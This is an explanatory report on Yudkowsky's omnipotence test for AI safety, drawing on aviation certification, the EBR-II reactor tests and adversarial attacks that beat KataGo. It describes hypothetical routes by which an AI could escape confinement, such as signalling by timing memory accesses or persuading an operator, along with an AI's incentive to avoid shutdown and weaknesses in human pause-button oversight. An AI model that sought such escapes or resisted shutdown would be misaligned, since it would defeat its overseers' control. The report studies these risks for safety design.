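# Is it reasonable to require that an AI be safe even if it could do anything?

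## What the omnipotence test asks and what critics object to

The omnipotence test is a proposed standard for the design of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A design passes if the AI would stay harmless, or stop safely, even after it suddenly came to know everything and could do anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, put it forward in 2016 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The test belongs to the study of alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its designers or users intend. Yudkowsky used the extreme case to look for faults in designs for machines of limited power, not to forecast an omnipotent one. The test's wording allows more than one reading, and whether it is reasonable to hold designers to it depends a good deal on which reading is meant.

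### The thought experiment and the bug rule

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks programmers whether their AI's code would lead somewhere bad if the AI suddenly knew all facts and could make any outcome happen just by choosing it. If so, he argues, the program in some sense "wanted" to hurt them all along, and only ignorance and weakness held it back. Since they wrote the program, he asks why they wouldn't write a different one.

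From this he concludes that if an AI will act in the real world, its developers should treat any predicted behaviour in which it might act destructively, given unlimited power, as a bug. Under this rule, a team has to fix such a bug even if it estimates the risk to be low enough that it would otherwise accept it.

He gives an invented example in which NASA finds that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and make a rocket's engines explode. Even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, the engineers would conclude that the program had a major fault, since correct flight software would not blow up the rocket under any arrangement of the planets. The alignment exposed a more general error in the program, which an ordinary input might also trigger.

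*AI safety mindset* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses the example again, this time with seven planets and a space probe, and explains where such strictness is unnecessary. A word processor's developer might sensibly wait for a customer to complain before hurrying to fix an exotic crash, but someone writing software for a hundred-million-dollar probe or a reactor's control rods cannot wait for a failure. Yudkowsky puts advanced AI at the far end of that scale. He also mentions the operating system OpenBSD, whose developers treat every crash as a security flaw, however odd the circumstances, because it means the program has gone outside the bounds they set for it. He concedes that even systems built this way sometimes fail.

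The analogy is imperfect because planets do occasionally line up, or nearly, but nothing will ever be omnipotent. Yudkowsky gives two reasons for designers to consider omnipotence anyway. First, nobody can become extremely confident about how powerful an advanced AI might get or how fast it might react, so any ceiling the designer assumes is a guess. He does not want such guesses to be "load-bearing", and a design that is safe with no ceiling doesn't depend on them. Second, an AI that would do something terrible with unlimited power prefers some terrible outcome to every acceptable one, and it may look for ways to reach that outcome with whatever power it has now.

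I think this second answer is stronger for anyone who doubts that huge jumps in capability are coming, though it applies only to an AI that has stable preferences and makes plans based on them.

### The non-adversarial principle

The test is a special case of a broader design rule. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, the human operators and an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can work across many domains as people do) should by design never come into conflict. The reasoning treats planning as search. An AI with the task of putting a strawberry on a plate searches possible strategies for one that ends with a strawberry on the plate. Designers might try to keep an AI off the internet by air-gapping the machine (giving it no network connection). But if the AI has any use for the internet, it is still searching for a way to get there, and the designers are relying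 on that search to fail.

Confining an AI works only if its designers have thought of every route out. Arbital gives two unusual examples: the AI might produce mobile-phone signals by timing its accesses to its own memory, or it might persuade an operator to let it out. It adds that neither is unexpected any more, since both have been written down. The routes to worry about are the ones nobody has listed. Under the principle, designers should therefore not build an AI that searches for a way out and then add safeguards to stop it. They should count the search as a design failure even when it finds nothing.

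Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes directing or limiting an AI from opposing it, for example with an air gap. A directed AI with full internet access does good things with it because its goals and understanding are good enough. A limited AI with the same access does nothing with it because its programmers have not yet cleared the internet as something for it to think about. An air gap is a form of opposition because the designers assume that the AI would act badly if it could, and try to stop it.

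Direction and limitation make up what Yudkowsky calls the first line of defence, the property a design relies on for safety. Barriers are fallbacks in case that property fails. In *Niceness is the first line of defense* (2017), Yudkowsky tells designers to plan first as if the barriers did not exist, so that the barriers do not distract them, and then to build them anyway. Similarly, a nuclear power plant has a concrete containment shell in case the core melts, but its operators do not treat the shell as a reason to allow a meltdown.

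Yudkowsky's text on the omnipotence test describes a procedure with two passes. Designers first assume that every fallback measure will fail, and they try to make an AI that stays harmless or fails safely no matter what it learns or becomes able to do. Then they assume that this effort has failed, and they add whatever barriers might still prevent a total catastrophe, such as a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. On the second pass, they assume the AI has only "realistic amounts of power" and must obey the laws of physics. Estimating what it can really do is useful here, and Yudkowsky calls that a reasonable project. The assumption of omnipotence applies only to the first pass, which is easy to miss in a one-line summary of the test.

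Yudkowsky does not rely on the barriers alone because he thinks they would not hold. According to *AI safety mindset*, security that stops a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task) from getting what it wants is "unobtainable", and even if we had it we would hardly be able to know. So Yudkowsky himself believes that one demand for safety against unlimited ability, the demand for perfect containment, is hopeless. He proposes the first line of defence to avoid depending on such containment.

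Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem, mostly because an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off.

### Who presses pause

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule by contrasting two designs. In one, the pause-button design, programmers monitor the AI for unexpected gains in power and stop it when they see one. If the AI acquires an ability that nobody has vetted, the monitoring has to detect it, and a person has to read the monitor, work out what it means, and press the button. The design protects people only if all of this happens before the new ability first causes serious harm. If the team looks at the readings once an hour and needs ten minutes to agree on what to do, it is assuming that no gain will cause serious harm within seventy minutes.

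That belief may be well supported. Perhaps the AI has never made a sharp jump, even over a whole day. Yudkowsky grants this but still objects, because the design's safety now depends on a background fact about speed that the designers have only estimated.

In the self-pausing design, the AI detects unvetted gains in its own capability and suspends itself until a programmer has approved them. Because the AI stays paused however long the review takes, the design no longer has to assume that humans can react faster than the AI can gain dangerous power.

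The detector still has to notice the gain, and the suspension has to take effect before the AI uses what it has gained, however large the gain was. Yudkowsky says only that it "ought to be possible" to recognise that something weird has happened and suspend to disk, meaning save the running program and halt it. He gives no mechanism. The designers now rely on their own code rather than on the pace of events, and they can at least inspect and change the code.

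He applies the same thinking to plans. With a blacklist, designers name the features of bad plans, and the AI may do anything else. If a new ability gives the AI many new options, the blacklist permits every bad one that the designers failed to foresee. With a whitelist, the AI may use only the kinds of plan that its users have approved, interpreted narrowly, so unfamiliar options are forbidden until someone approves them.

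### Three demands that are easy to confuse

This report uses its own notation to distinguish three demands. Yudkowsky and the critics discussed here do not use it. Let *c* be the AI's level of capability and *x* the situation in which it acts.

- **Universal reading:** for every *c* and every *x*, the AI acts safely.
- **Fail-safe reading:** let *K* be the range of capability that people have checked. Whenever *c* is outside *K*, the AI suspends itself and waits for approval.
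- **Bounded standard:** for every *c* up to a limit *C*, and for every *x* among the situations the designers expect, the AI acts safely with probability at least 1 − *e*, where *e* is a small number that they state in advance.

Ordinary testing can support the bounded standard. If an AI completes 3,000 independent trials, drawn fairly from the expected situations, without failing, a statistician can say with about 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate in those situations is below one in a thousand. But the trials give no direct evidence about a more capable AI or about other situations. The universal reading covers both and allows no failures, so no finite number of trials could establish it.

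The fail-safe reading is harder to classify. It doesn't cover what the AI does while *c* stays inside *K*, so a designer needs another standard for that range, and the natural choice is the bounded one with *C* at the top of *K*. Under the two standards together, the AI must be very probably safe where people have checked it and must stop everywhere else. This is far less demanding than requiring good conduct at every level of power, but the stopping still has to work for every *c* outside *K*, including levels far above anything the designers have seen.

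Yudkowsky's test is weaker than the universal reading. Under his definition, an AI passes if, after a sudden jump to unlimited power, it stays aligned, causes no catastrophe, or fails safely. An AI that froze whenever it gained a new ability would therefore pass, even if it were useless. He grants that an AGI might have no safe way to use unlimited power. Such a design fails the universal reading, but he thinks it can pass his test by noticing the change and suspending itself. Likewise, according to the page on directing and limiting, designers should think as if the AI will get internet access on an arbitrary day, and should therefore build one that does not want to act in newly opened domains until a programmer has done something to permit it.

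He also does not consistently ask for certainty. The definition is about what one should expect, and elsewhere the standard is a "reasonable expectation". But a few lines below the definition he counts a lack of "assured reliability" as a sign of some deeper flaw, and the goal on the page about niceness is an AI that will not want to hurt us regardless of how much power it has. The universal reading therefore has some basis in the text, but it is not what the definition requires.

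His later essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) sets a very low bar for outcomes. He says he wants only justified cause to believe that a usefully powerful AGI will not kill literally everyone, and that anyone who thinks he is asking for stricter alignment than this has misread him. This is compatible with the omnipotence test, since one can believe that even a modest result requires a strict method. The essay is about what result would count as success, while the test is about how to design for it.

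### The objections

In an early challenge, a commenter on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, whom a later reply calls Paul, asked whether an AI made of many interacting subsystems must stay safe even if one of them becomes omniscient while the others do not. He wrote that this would be nice to have, but "it seems pretty ambitious", and he did not expect large gaps in power to open up unnoticed. He thought whether to design for such gaps depended on how plausible they were. A reply again proposed the self-pausing design, in which the AI detects when subsystem A gets too far ahead of subsystem B, then limits A or suspends itself. Another participant pointed out that Paul had called the scenario unlikely, not safe.

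The disagreement is over whether a safety argument may rely on a failure being unlikely. The bounded standard allows this as long as someone quantifies the probability. Yudkowsky's rule does not allow it in the first line of defence. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) later called this property robustness to relative scale. He is wary of proposals that are not robust to changes in capability, but he accepts that people may have to depend on such systems and take care not to push them too far.

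Since then the objections to demands of this kind have come down to four charges.

1. The demand is unachievable. Every engineered thing has limits beyond which it fails, so a standard with no limits is one that nothing has ever met.
2. It makes alignment impossible by definition. If a superintelligence is an AI that can get whatever it wants and that humans cannot understand, then no human design could constrain it, and the definition has settled the question before any engineering begins.
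3. It is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. However well an AI behaves, someone can always reply that it would behave differently with more power.
4. It is aimed at the wrong systems. The AIs that people actually build are limited and improve by degrees, and worrying about an all-powerful one draws attention away from them.

Most people who make these objections are criticizing something broader than Yudkowsky's text. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), makes arguments that support two of the objections. He argues that once an imagined technology is far enough from anything we understand, it becomes like magic, and claims about it are "no longer falsifiable". He also expects superintelligent machines to arrive only after long experience with less capable ones. He is criticizing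 the fear of AGI in general. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), uses language closer to Yudkowsky's. He ridicules the premise that humans could be gifted enough to design "an omniscient and omnipotent AI" yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. But he is attacking stories in which such a machine gets loose, whereas Yudkowsky imagines one to check a design before anybody runs it.

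In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that writers on alignment focus too much on AIs that we could trust with arbitrary amounts of power. In a footnote, he cites the "omni test" as "an especially extreme instance".

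## Airliners and reactors: what safety engineering demands

Critics who call the omnipotence test unachievable cite everything engineers have built so far as evidence. Civil aviation is a good case for checking this argument because its regulators specify how rare a catastrophe must be.

### One in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration explains its standard to makers of large airliners in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The maker lists the failure conditions that an aircraft's systems could produce, grades each by its effects, and shows that the worse a condition is, the less likely it is.

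| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, a crew less able to cope | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 1 in 10 million |
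| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

The legal term for the bottom row is "extremely improbable", which the FAA takes to mean that nobody expects the condition to occur even once in the combined working lives of all aircraft of that type.

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from the accident record. In the 1970s there were roughly four accidents per million flying hours worldwide, according to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that was four per 10 million hours, and the objective became fewer than one per 10 million. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. This limit is less strict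 than it sounds when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about one in ten.

The rule also applies only inside stated limits. A maker has to consider the operating envelope in the flight manual, any extension of it for emergencies, and the turbulence, lightning and rain that an aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet. The FAA assumes that the airline follows approved procedures for flight and maintenance. The maker doesn't have to show that an airliner would survive a dive at twice its maximum speed. This is almost exactly the bounded standard, with the envelope as the limit and one in a billion per hour as the stated probability.

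However, one part of the rule requires designers to assume that any single component or connection will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure that the result is not catastrophic. A manufacturer normally can't avoid this requirement by arguing that a particular valve hardly ever sticks, though the FAA makes exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or that matter only in extremely rare conditions. Yudkowsky's bug rule likewise makes no allowance for low risk. Aviation regulators are this strict only about single failures, and they assess combinations of failures by their probability.

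The FAA also drops the calculation for certain escape and emergency-lighting equipment. Evacuations vary so much that the agency could not define suitable scenarios, so it asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

### Why nobody can test for it

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). If engineers see no failures in *T* hours, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have made such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline rate solves e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ*T* = ln 20, which is nearly 3. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*T*.

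*T* must be 3 billion hours to bring the bound down to one in a billion. One aircraft flying day and night would need some 340,000 years, and a single failure in that time would leave the bound above one in a billion. A thousand aircraft would need 340 years, which is presumably longer than the model would stay in service.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for a way round this and concluded that there wasn't one. Their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years.

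They also tried a shortcut called a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The match with the figure above is a coincidence.

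Redundancy helps less with software than with hardware. Engineers duplicate hardware because two units with separate power supplies rarely break at the same moment. They can likewise have several teams write the same program and use the majority output, but different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

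Testers also cannot easily discover such a link between rare failures. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers would probably see no joint failure in a century of testing. If they concluded that the versions failed independently, they would rate the system about 300 times safer than it is.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for *t* hours without a fault. Under their model, the program has an even chance of running another *t* hours without one. To have the same confidence in a billion fault-free hours, the observer must either have already seen a billion or have been nearly convinced of the program's reliability before the test began.

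Regulators certify aircraft software anyway. The industry committees behind the airborne software standard declined to set failure rates for software, because available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level. They prescribed good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. British regulators certified the Airbus A320, but *Design for Validation* quotes one of their officials conceding that they could not fully verify its software.

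British nuclear guidelines dealt with the same problem by never letting assessors assume that a safety-critical program would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it through separate protection.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that their basic message was still valid after two decades. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers must still question whether the simulator is faithful and whether the method of checking the results can be trusted. They deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can establish, since that depends on the system and the evidence.

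They also point out that reviews and proofs give some reason to believe that a program has no faults at all (formally verified software is the extreme case), but much less reason to believe that it fails once in a billion hours rather than once in a million. When failures have to be extremely rare, engineers may therefore have more evidence about whether the design is right than about how often it fails. Yudkowsky's test for AI is a question of the first kind, and the history of aviation software makes it look less eccentric.

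### Four seconds in the 737 MAX

Judging a design this way still requires assumptions, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed how much can depend on a single one. The aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The pilots lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

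Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. They graded this "major" in normal flight because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. A major condition may occur ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one and, unlike a catastrophic one, may result from a single failure, so Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor.

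The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested its assumption about how pilots would respond by triggering MCAS alone in a simulator. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also made the control column vibrate and set off warnings about speed and altitude, and the crews had to work out what to deal with first. A congressional committee later reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

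As with Yudkowsky's pause-button design, everyone's safety depended on an estimate of how fast a person would step in. The four-second estimate was consistent with the regulator's own guidance. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on such estimates, and in its 2024 circular the FAA asks makers to document failure modes and the associated pilot response times.

But Boeing fixed MCAS without requiring it to be safe with unlimited power. It made the system compare two sensors, act only once per event, and never push the nose down harder than a pilot could pull it up. A defender of the bounded standard can fairly say that the standard was sound and Boeing had set the wrong bounds. Yudkowsky would answer that bounded standards fail in this way, because a dangerous bound can seem reasonable to the people who set it.

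### A reactor that stopped itself

In Arbital's nuclear analogy, the containment shell stands for the fallback measure. Argonne National Laboratory's small Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho better illustrates the first line of defence. It used liquid sodium as coolant and metal fuel instead of the usual ceramic. On 3 April 1986, its engineers ran it at full power (62.5 megawatts of heat), disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the main cooling pumps.

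The sodium leaving the core heated up by roughly 200 degrees Celsius within the first minute, then cooled as the chain reaction died away. After about five minutes the power was close to zero. Later that day the engineers brought the reactor back to full power and stopped the flow in the secondary circuit, which carried heat out of the plant. The pool of sodium around the core slowly warmed by about 40 degrees, and again the reactor shut itself down. Neither test damaged the fuel.

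Thermal expansion stopped the reactor. A chain reaction continues only if enough neutrons hit other fuel atoms before they escape from the core. As the sodium heated up, it became less dense, the fuel and the steel structure around it expanded slightly, more neutrons escaped, and the reaction slowed. The metal fuel helped because it conducts heat well and so runs only a little hotter than the coolant. Ceramic fuel is much hotter inside, and as it cools it restores some of the reactivity that expansion has removed. Radioactive decay keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, about 6 per cent of full power at first, but natural convection in the sodium carried this heat into the pool.

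The overheating itself shut the reactor down, without any action by an operator, sensor or computer. Three weeks later a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test for which the operators had also disabled safety systems. That reactor tended to do the opposite, gaining power as its cooling water turned to steam.

The EBR-II tests covered two kinds of accident, both starting from normal operation in an undamaged reactor. The engineers had worked up to them through milder trials. The tests did not cover a sudden withdrawal of the control rods, a blocked coolant channel or a sodium fire. EBR-II was also small, generating about 20 megawatts of electricity. In a much larger core, boiling sodium can speed up the reaction. Even in EBR-II, a violent enough surge of power could have melted fuel before the expansion took effect. The tests therefore give good grounds for trusting the reactor to stop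 after disturbances like these two, but not after every possible disturbance.

Yudkowsky's self-pausing AI would work in a similar way, but would respond to unvetted capability instead of heat. However, metal expands when heated, with or without a detector, and nobody has yet found a comparable law that makes a program stop as it becomes more capable.

### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that people who try to settle the safety of superintelligence in advance misunderstand engineering. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his time as chief AI scientist at Meta, he attributes to "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world" the belief that a superintelligent system with one slight error will take over as soon as somebody turns it on. He compares this to putting a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without any test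 flights, which he says nobody would be stupid enough to do. Airliners became safe through decades of "fine tuning and careful engineering", he says, and while anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, designing a reliable one takes expertise.

In another version of the argument, reported by Fortune (2023), he asks how anyone in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe when turbojets did not exist. In both versions he attacks a forecast of sudden takeover and the belief that safety is impossible, but he does not mention the omnipotence test.

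LeCun has not softened his position since. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. At an event in Seoul the same month, he said that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

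The history of jets supports LeCun up to a point. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, then put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurized its cabin until the metal cracked from fatigue. Later airliners were safer because of what they learned. But de Havilland had run fatigue tests before the crashes, and the test cabin had survived many times more simulated flights than the real planes flew, apparently because an earlier overpressure test had strengthened it, so it took the accidents to teach engineers the lesson. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer saying that aviation's trial and error killed thousands of passengers.

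This kind of learning works only if investigators survive the failures and can work out the cause, so it matters a great deal whether AI allows only one try. Each change must also make the system more reliable. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, who were not writing about AI, accepted that a series of small changes, each in service long enough to build up a convincing record, could lead to extremely high reliability. They warned that the method works only if engineers understand how the parts interact. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load onto another that wasn't designed to bear it, and some large software systems eventually become so hard to change safely that the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

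Testing also has diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often are found and fixed first. In one command and control system, extending the total testing time nearly twelvefold raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Data from some large systems suggested that a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

AI developers can collect trials much faster than aircraft makers can, which counts in LeCun's favour. A chatbot that answered a billion messages a day would reach 3 billion trials in three days, and Butler and Finelli's calculations allow for extreme reliability figures where testing runs far faster than real use. But somebody still has to judge whether each answer was harmless. Developers also have to restart the count for a new model unless it closely resembles the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini observed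 that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

LeCun relies on design as well as refinement. In the TIME interview, he proposes hard-wiring an AI's objectives so that "by construction" it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's first line of defence than to a programme of test flights. LeCun thinks designing the guardrails is not so hard, because it is somewhat like designing laws for people. But tax lawyers find loopholes in laws, so the comparison may be less reassuring than he thinks.

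### How much risk Yudkowsky would accept

Yudkowsky does not require perfect safety, though some complain that he wants a perfection no engineer delivers. In *AGI Ruin* he says explicitly that he is not talking about "provable" alignment or absolute certainty that an AI won't kill everyone. If someone could get a powerful AGI to carry out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with a less than fifty per cent chance of "killing more than one billion people", he writes, "I'll take it". He regards smaller risks as a luxury. By a pivotal task he means one with effects large enough to stop anybody else from building an AGI that destroys the world. People sometimes quote him as accepting a less than even chance of killing a billion people, which is fair as long as they include the condition about the task.

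Yudkowsky asks for far less safety than engineers routinely deliver. No regulator would certify a lift at the level of risk he accepts, let alone an airliner. So he is not being a perfectionist about how much risk is tolerable.

The same person wants designs that would stay safe even if the AI were omnipotent. This is odd, but his next claim helps to explain it. He thinks that anyone who got the risk below near-certainty could probably get it under 5 per cent with only slightly more effort. On this view, misalignment is like a design fault, which a system either has or lacks. Butler and Finelli describe software similarly, saying that it doesn't wear out and that its faults are there from the first day. If an AI's goals are faulty in this way, adding barriers may lower the odds of failure on any particular day, but the fault remains. It therefore makes sense to look for the fault under the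 conditions most likely to expose it, and the omnipotence test is one way to do that.

None of this addresses LeCun's main point, which is that catastrophe is nowhere near certain. Someone who agrees with him will not see an offer to settle for even odds as generous.

### Machines that can afford to stop

No airliner or reactor meets the universal reading. As far as anyone can tell, airliners meet the bounded standard, and much of the evidence comes from years of service after certification. The EBR-II reactor comes close to the fail-safe reading for two disturbances whose size its engineers could calculate beforehand.

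An airliner could not meet the fail-safe reading even in principle, because it would crash if it switched itself off on leaving its approved envelope. The FAA uses "fail-safe" to mean that an aircraft can lose a part and keep flying. A train or a lift can stop safely, and so can a reactor if something carries off the remaining heat. Whether an AI can stop safely depends on its job. A program that drafts letters can suspend itself at any moment with little inconvenience, while one that balances a power grid would need someone ready to take over. Designers who want to pass Yudkowsky's test by pausing the AI therefore have to keep it out of work in which a pause is dangerous, or arrange the handover before they switch it on.

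## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The engineers at EBR-II could calculate how the reactor's metal would expand before they switched off the pumps. Nobody can predict a neural network's behavior this way. A neural network is a program whose developers adjust its internal numbers until it performs well on examples or in practice games, and the developers find out what it does mostly by trying it. Critics who call the omnipotence test unachievable can therefore ask whether any learned system meets a worst-case standard, even in a small, closed domain.

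A safety requirement of this kind ought to be easy to meet in the board game Go, because the rules are fixed, a player can only place a stone or pass, and the best programs are far stronger than any human.

### Average-case and worst-case performance

Program *p* beats opponent *q* with probability *u*(*p*, *q*). The program's average-case performance is the mean of *u* over the opponents it is likely to meet, and its worst-case performance is the lowest value of *u* over all opponents the rules allow. The average can be close to 1 even when the worst case is close to 0.

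Researchers can estimate a Go program's average win rate by playing enough games. They can't compute its worst-case win rate, because Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so they search for an opponent that often beats the program. If they find one that wins 97 per cent of its games against the program, the worst-case win rate is at most 3 per cent. If they don't find one, such an opponent may still exist.

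There was some reason to expect Go programs trained by self-play to be hard to exploit. In theory, an idealised form of self-play, in which a program practises against itself, converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for a weakness in KataGo, which had learned by self-play and was then the strongest Go program available to the public.

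### Beating KataGo without playing well

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. The program also searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" is roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random play and learned only from its own moves, because the researchers wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It looked ahead by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they did not let the adversary use its internal numbers. A random player loses to a strong one almost every time, so they began with early,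 weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

The researchers' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. But repeating the training against the patched program produced a new adversary that won in a different way.

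This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

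The adversary is poor at ordinary Go. Wang and colleagues let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. It also lost to a beginner on the research team.

People can also learn the trick. Another team member, an expert player, studied the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server without help from a program. The same player won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used the strategy against several leading programs.

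Searching further ahead helps KataGo but doesn't eliminate the weakness. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits. KataGo could still have won from each position, but it chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion visits.

### Three attempts at a repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) wanted a program that avoids game-losing blunders no human would make, and that nobody can reliably beat with an adversary trained with little compute. This is a modest target that doesn't require perfect play. They tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

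KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence in December 2022, when the program began playing a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The resulting networks no longer lost to the original adversary. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network might judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large shapes, and a vision transformer does not have the same bias towards nearby points.

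| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known ring positions (network of December 2023) | 512 | 91%, by a new trick |
| The same network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence (network of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, against another adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

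In the new attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. Most of the other reliable attacks again used rings, with variations that make little difference to a human player. The program produced after nine rounds could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, but it had not learned to handle rings in general.

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a faster way of generating varied attacks might produce a robust program.

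The newest KataGo network in these Go results dates from May 2024. Researchers have since trained language models on the same principle, against attackers that keep learning. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that a model trained jointly with its attacker failed much less often under attacks adapted to it, though it still failed sometimes. In *GPT-Red* (2026), robustness on held-out tests rose fairly steadily as self-play went on. This is progress, but a score on held-out tests averages over the attacks in them and doesn't limit how badly the model could do against the worst attack.

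### Can a standard that nothing meets be the test?

A critic can argue from the Go results that a worst-case standard cannot decide which systems to deploy, because it would reject them all. Researchers have not made a program robust even in Go, which has fixed rules and far fewer possible actions per turn than the real world. The critic would say they are even less likely to succeed with an AI that reads email or runs a laboratory. Yet people use imperfect learned systems every day and benefit from them.

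Neither team of Go researchers draws this conclusion, and both want more work on robustness. The evidence also does not show that the standard is impossible. Three defences failed, but others remain untried, including methods that have worked well in poker and the board game Stratego. Human amateurs also easily learn to avoid the ring.

The critic's better point is about relevance, and computer vision researchers had made it years earlier. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a learned system err. In a well-known kind, the attacker changes a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but a program then misclassifies it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that dozens of papers on defences assumed an unrealistic attacker who receives a random picture and may alter it only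 a little. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the change invisible, and found no compelling case.

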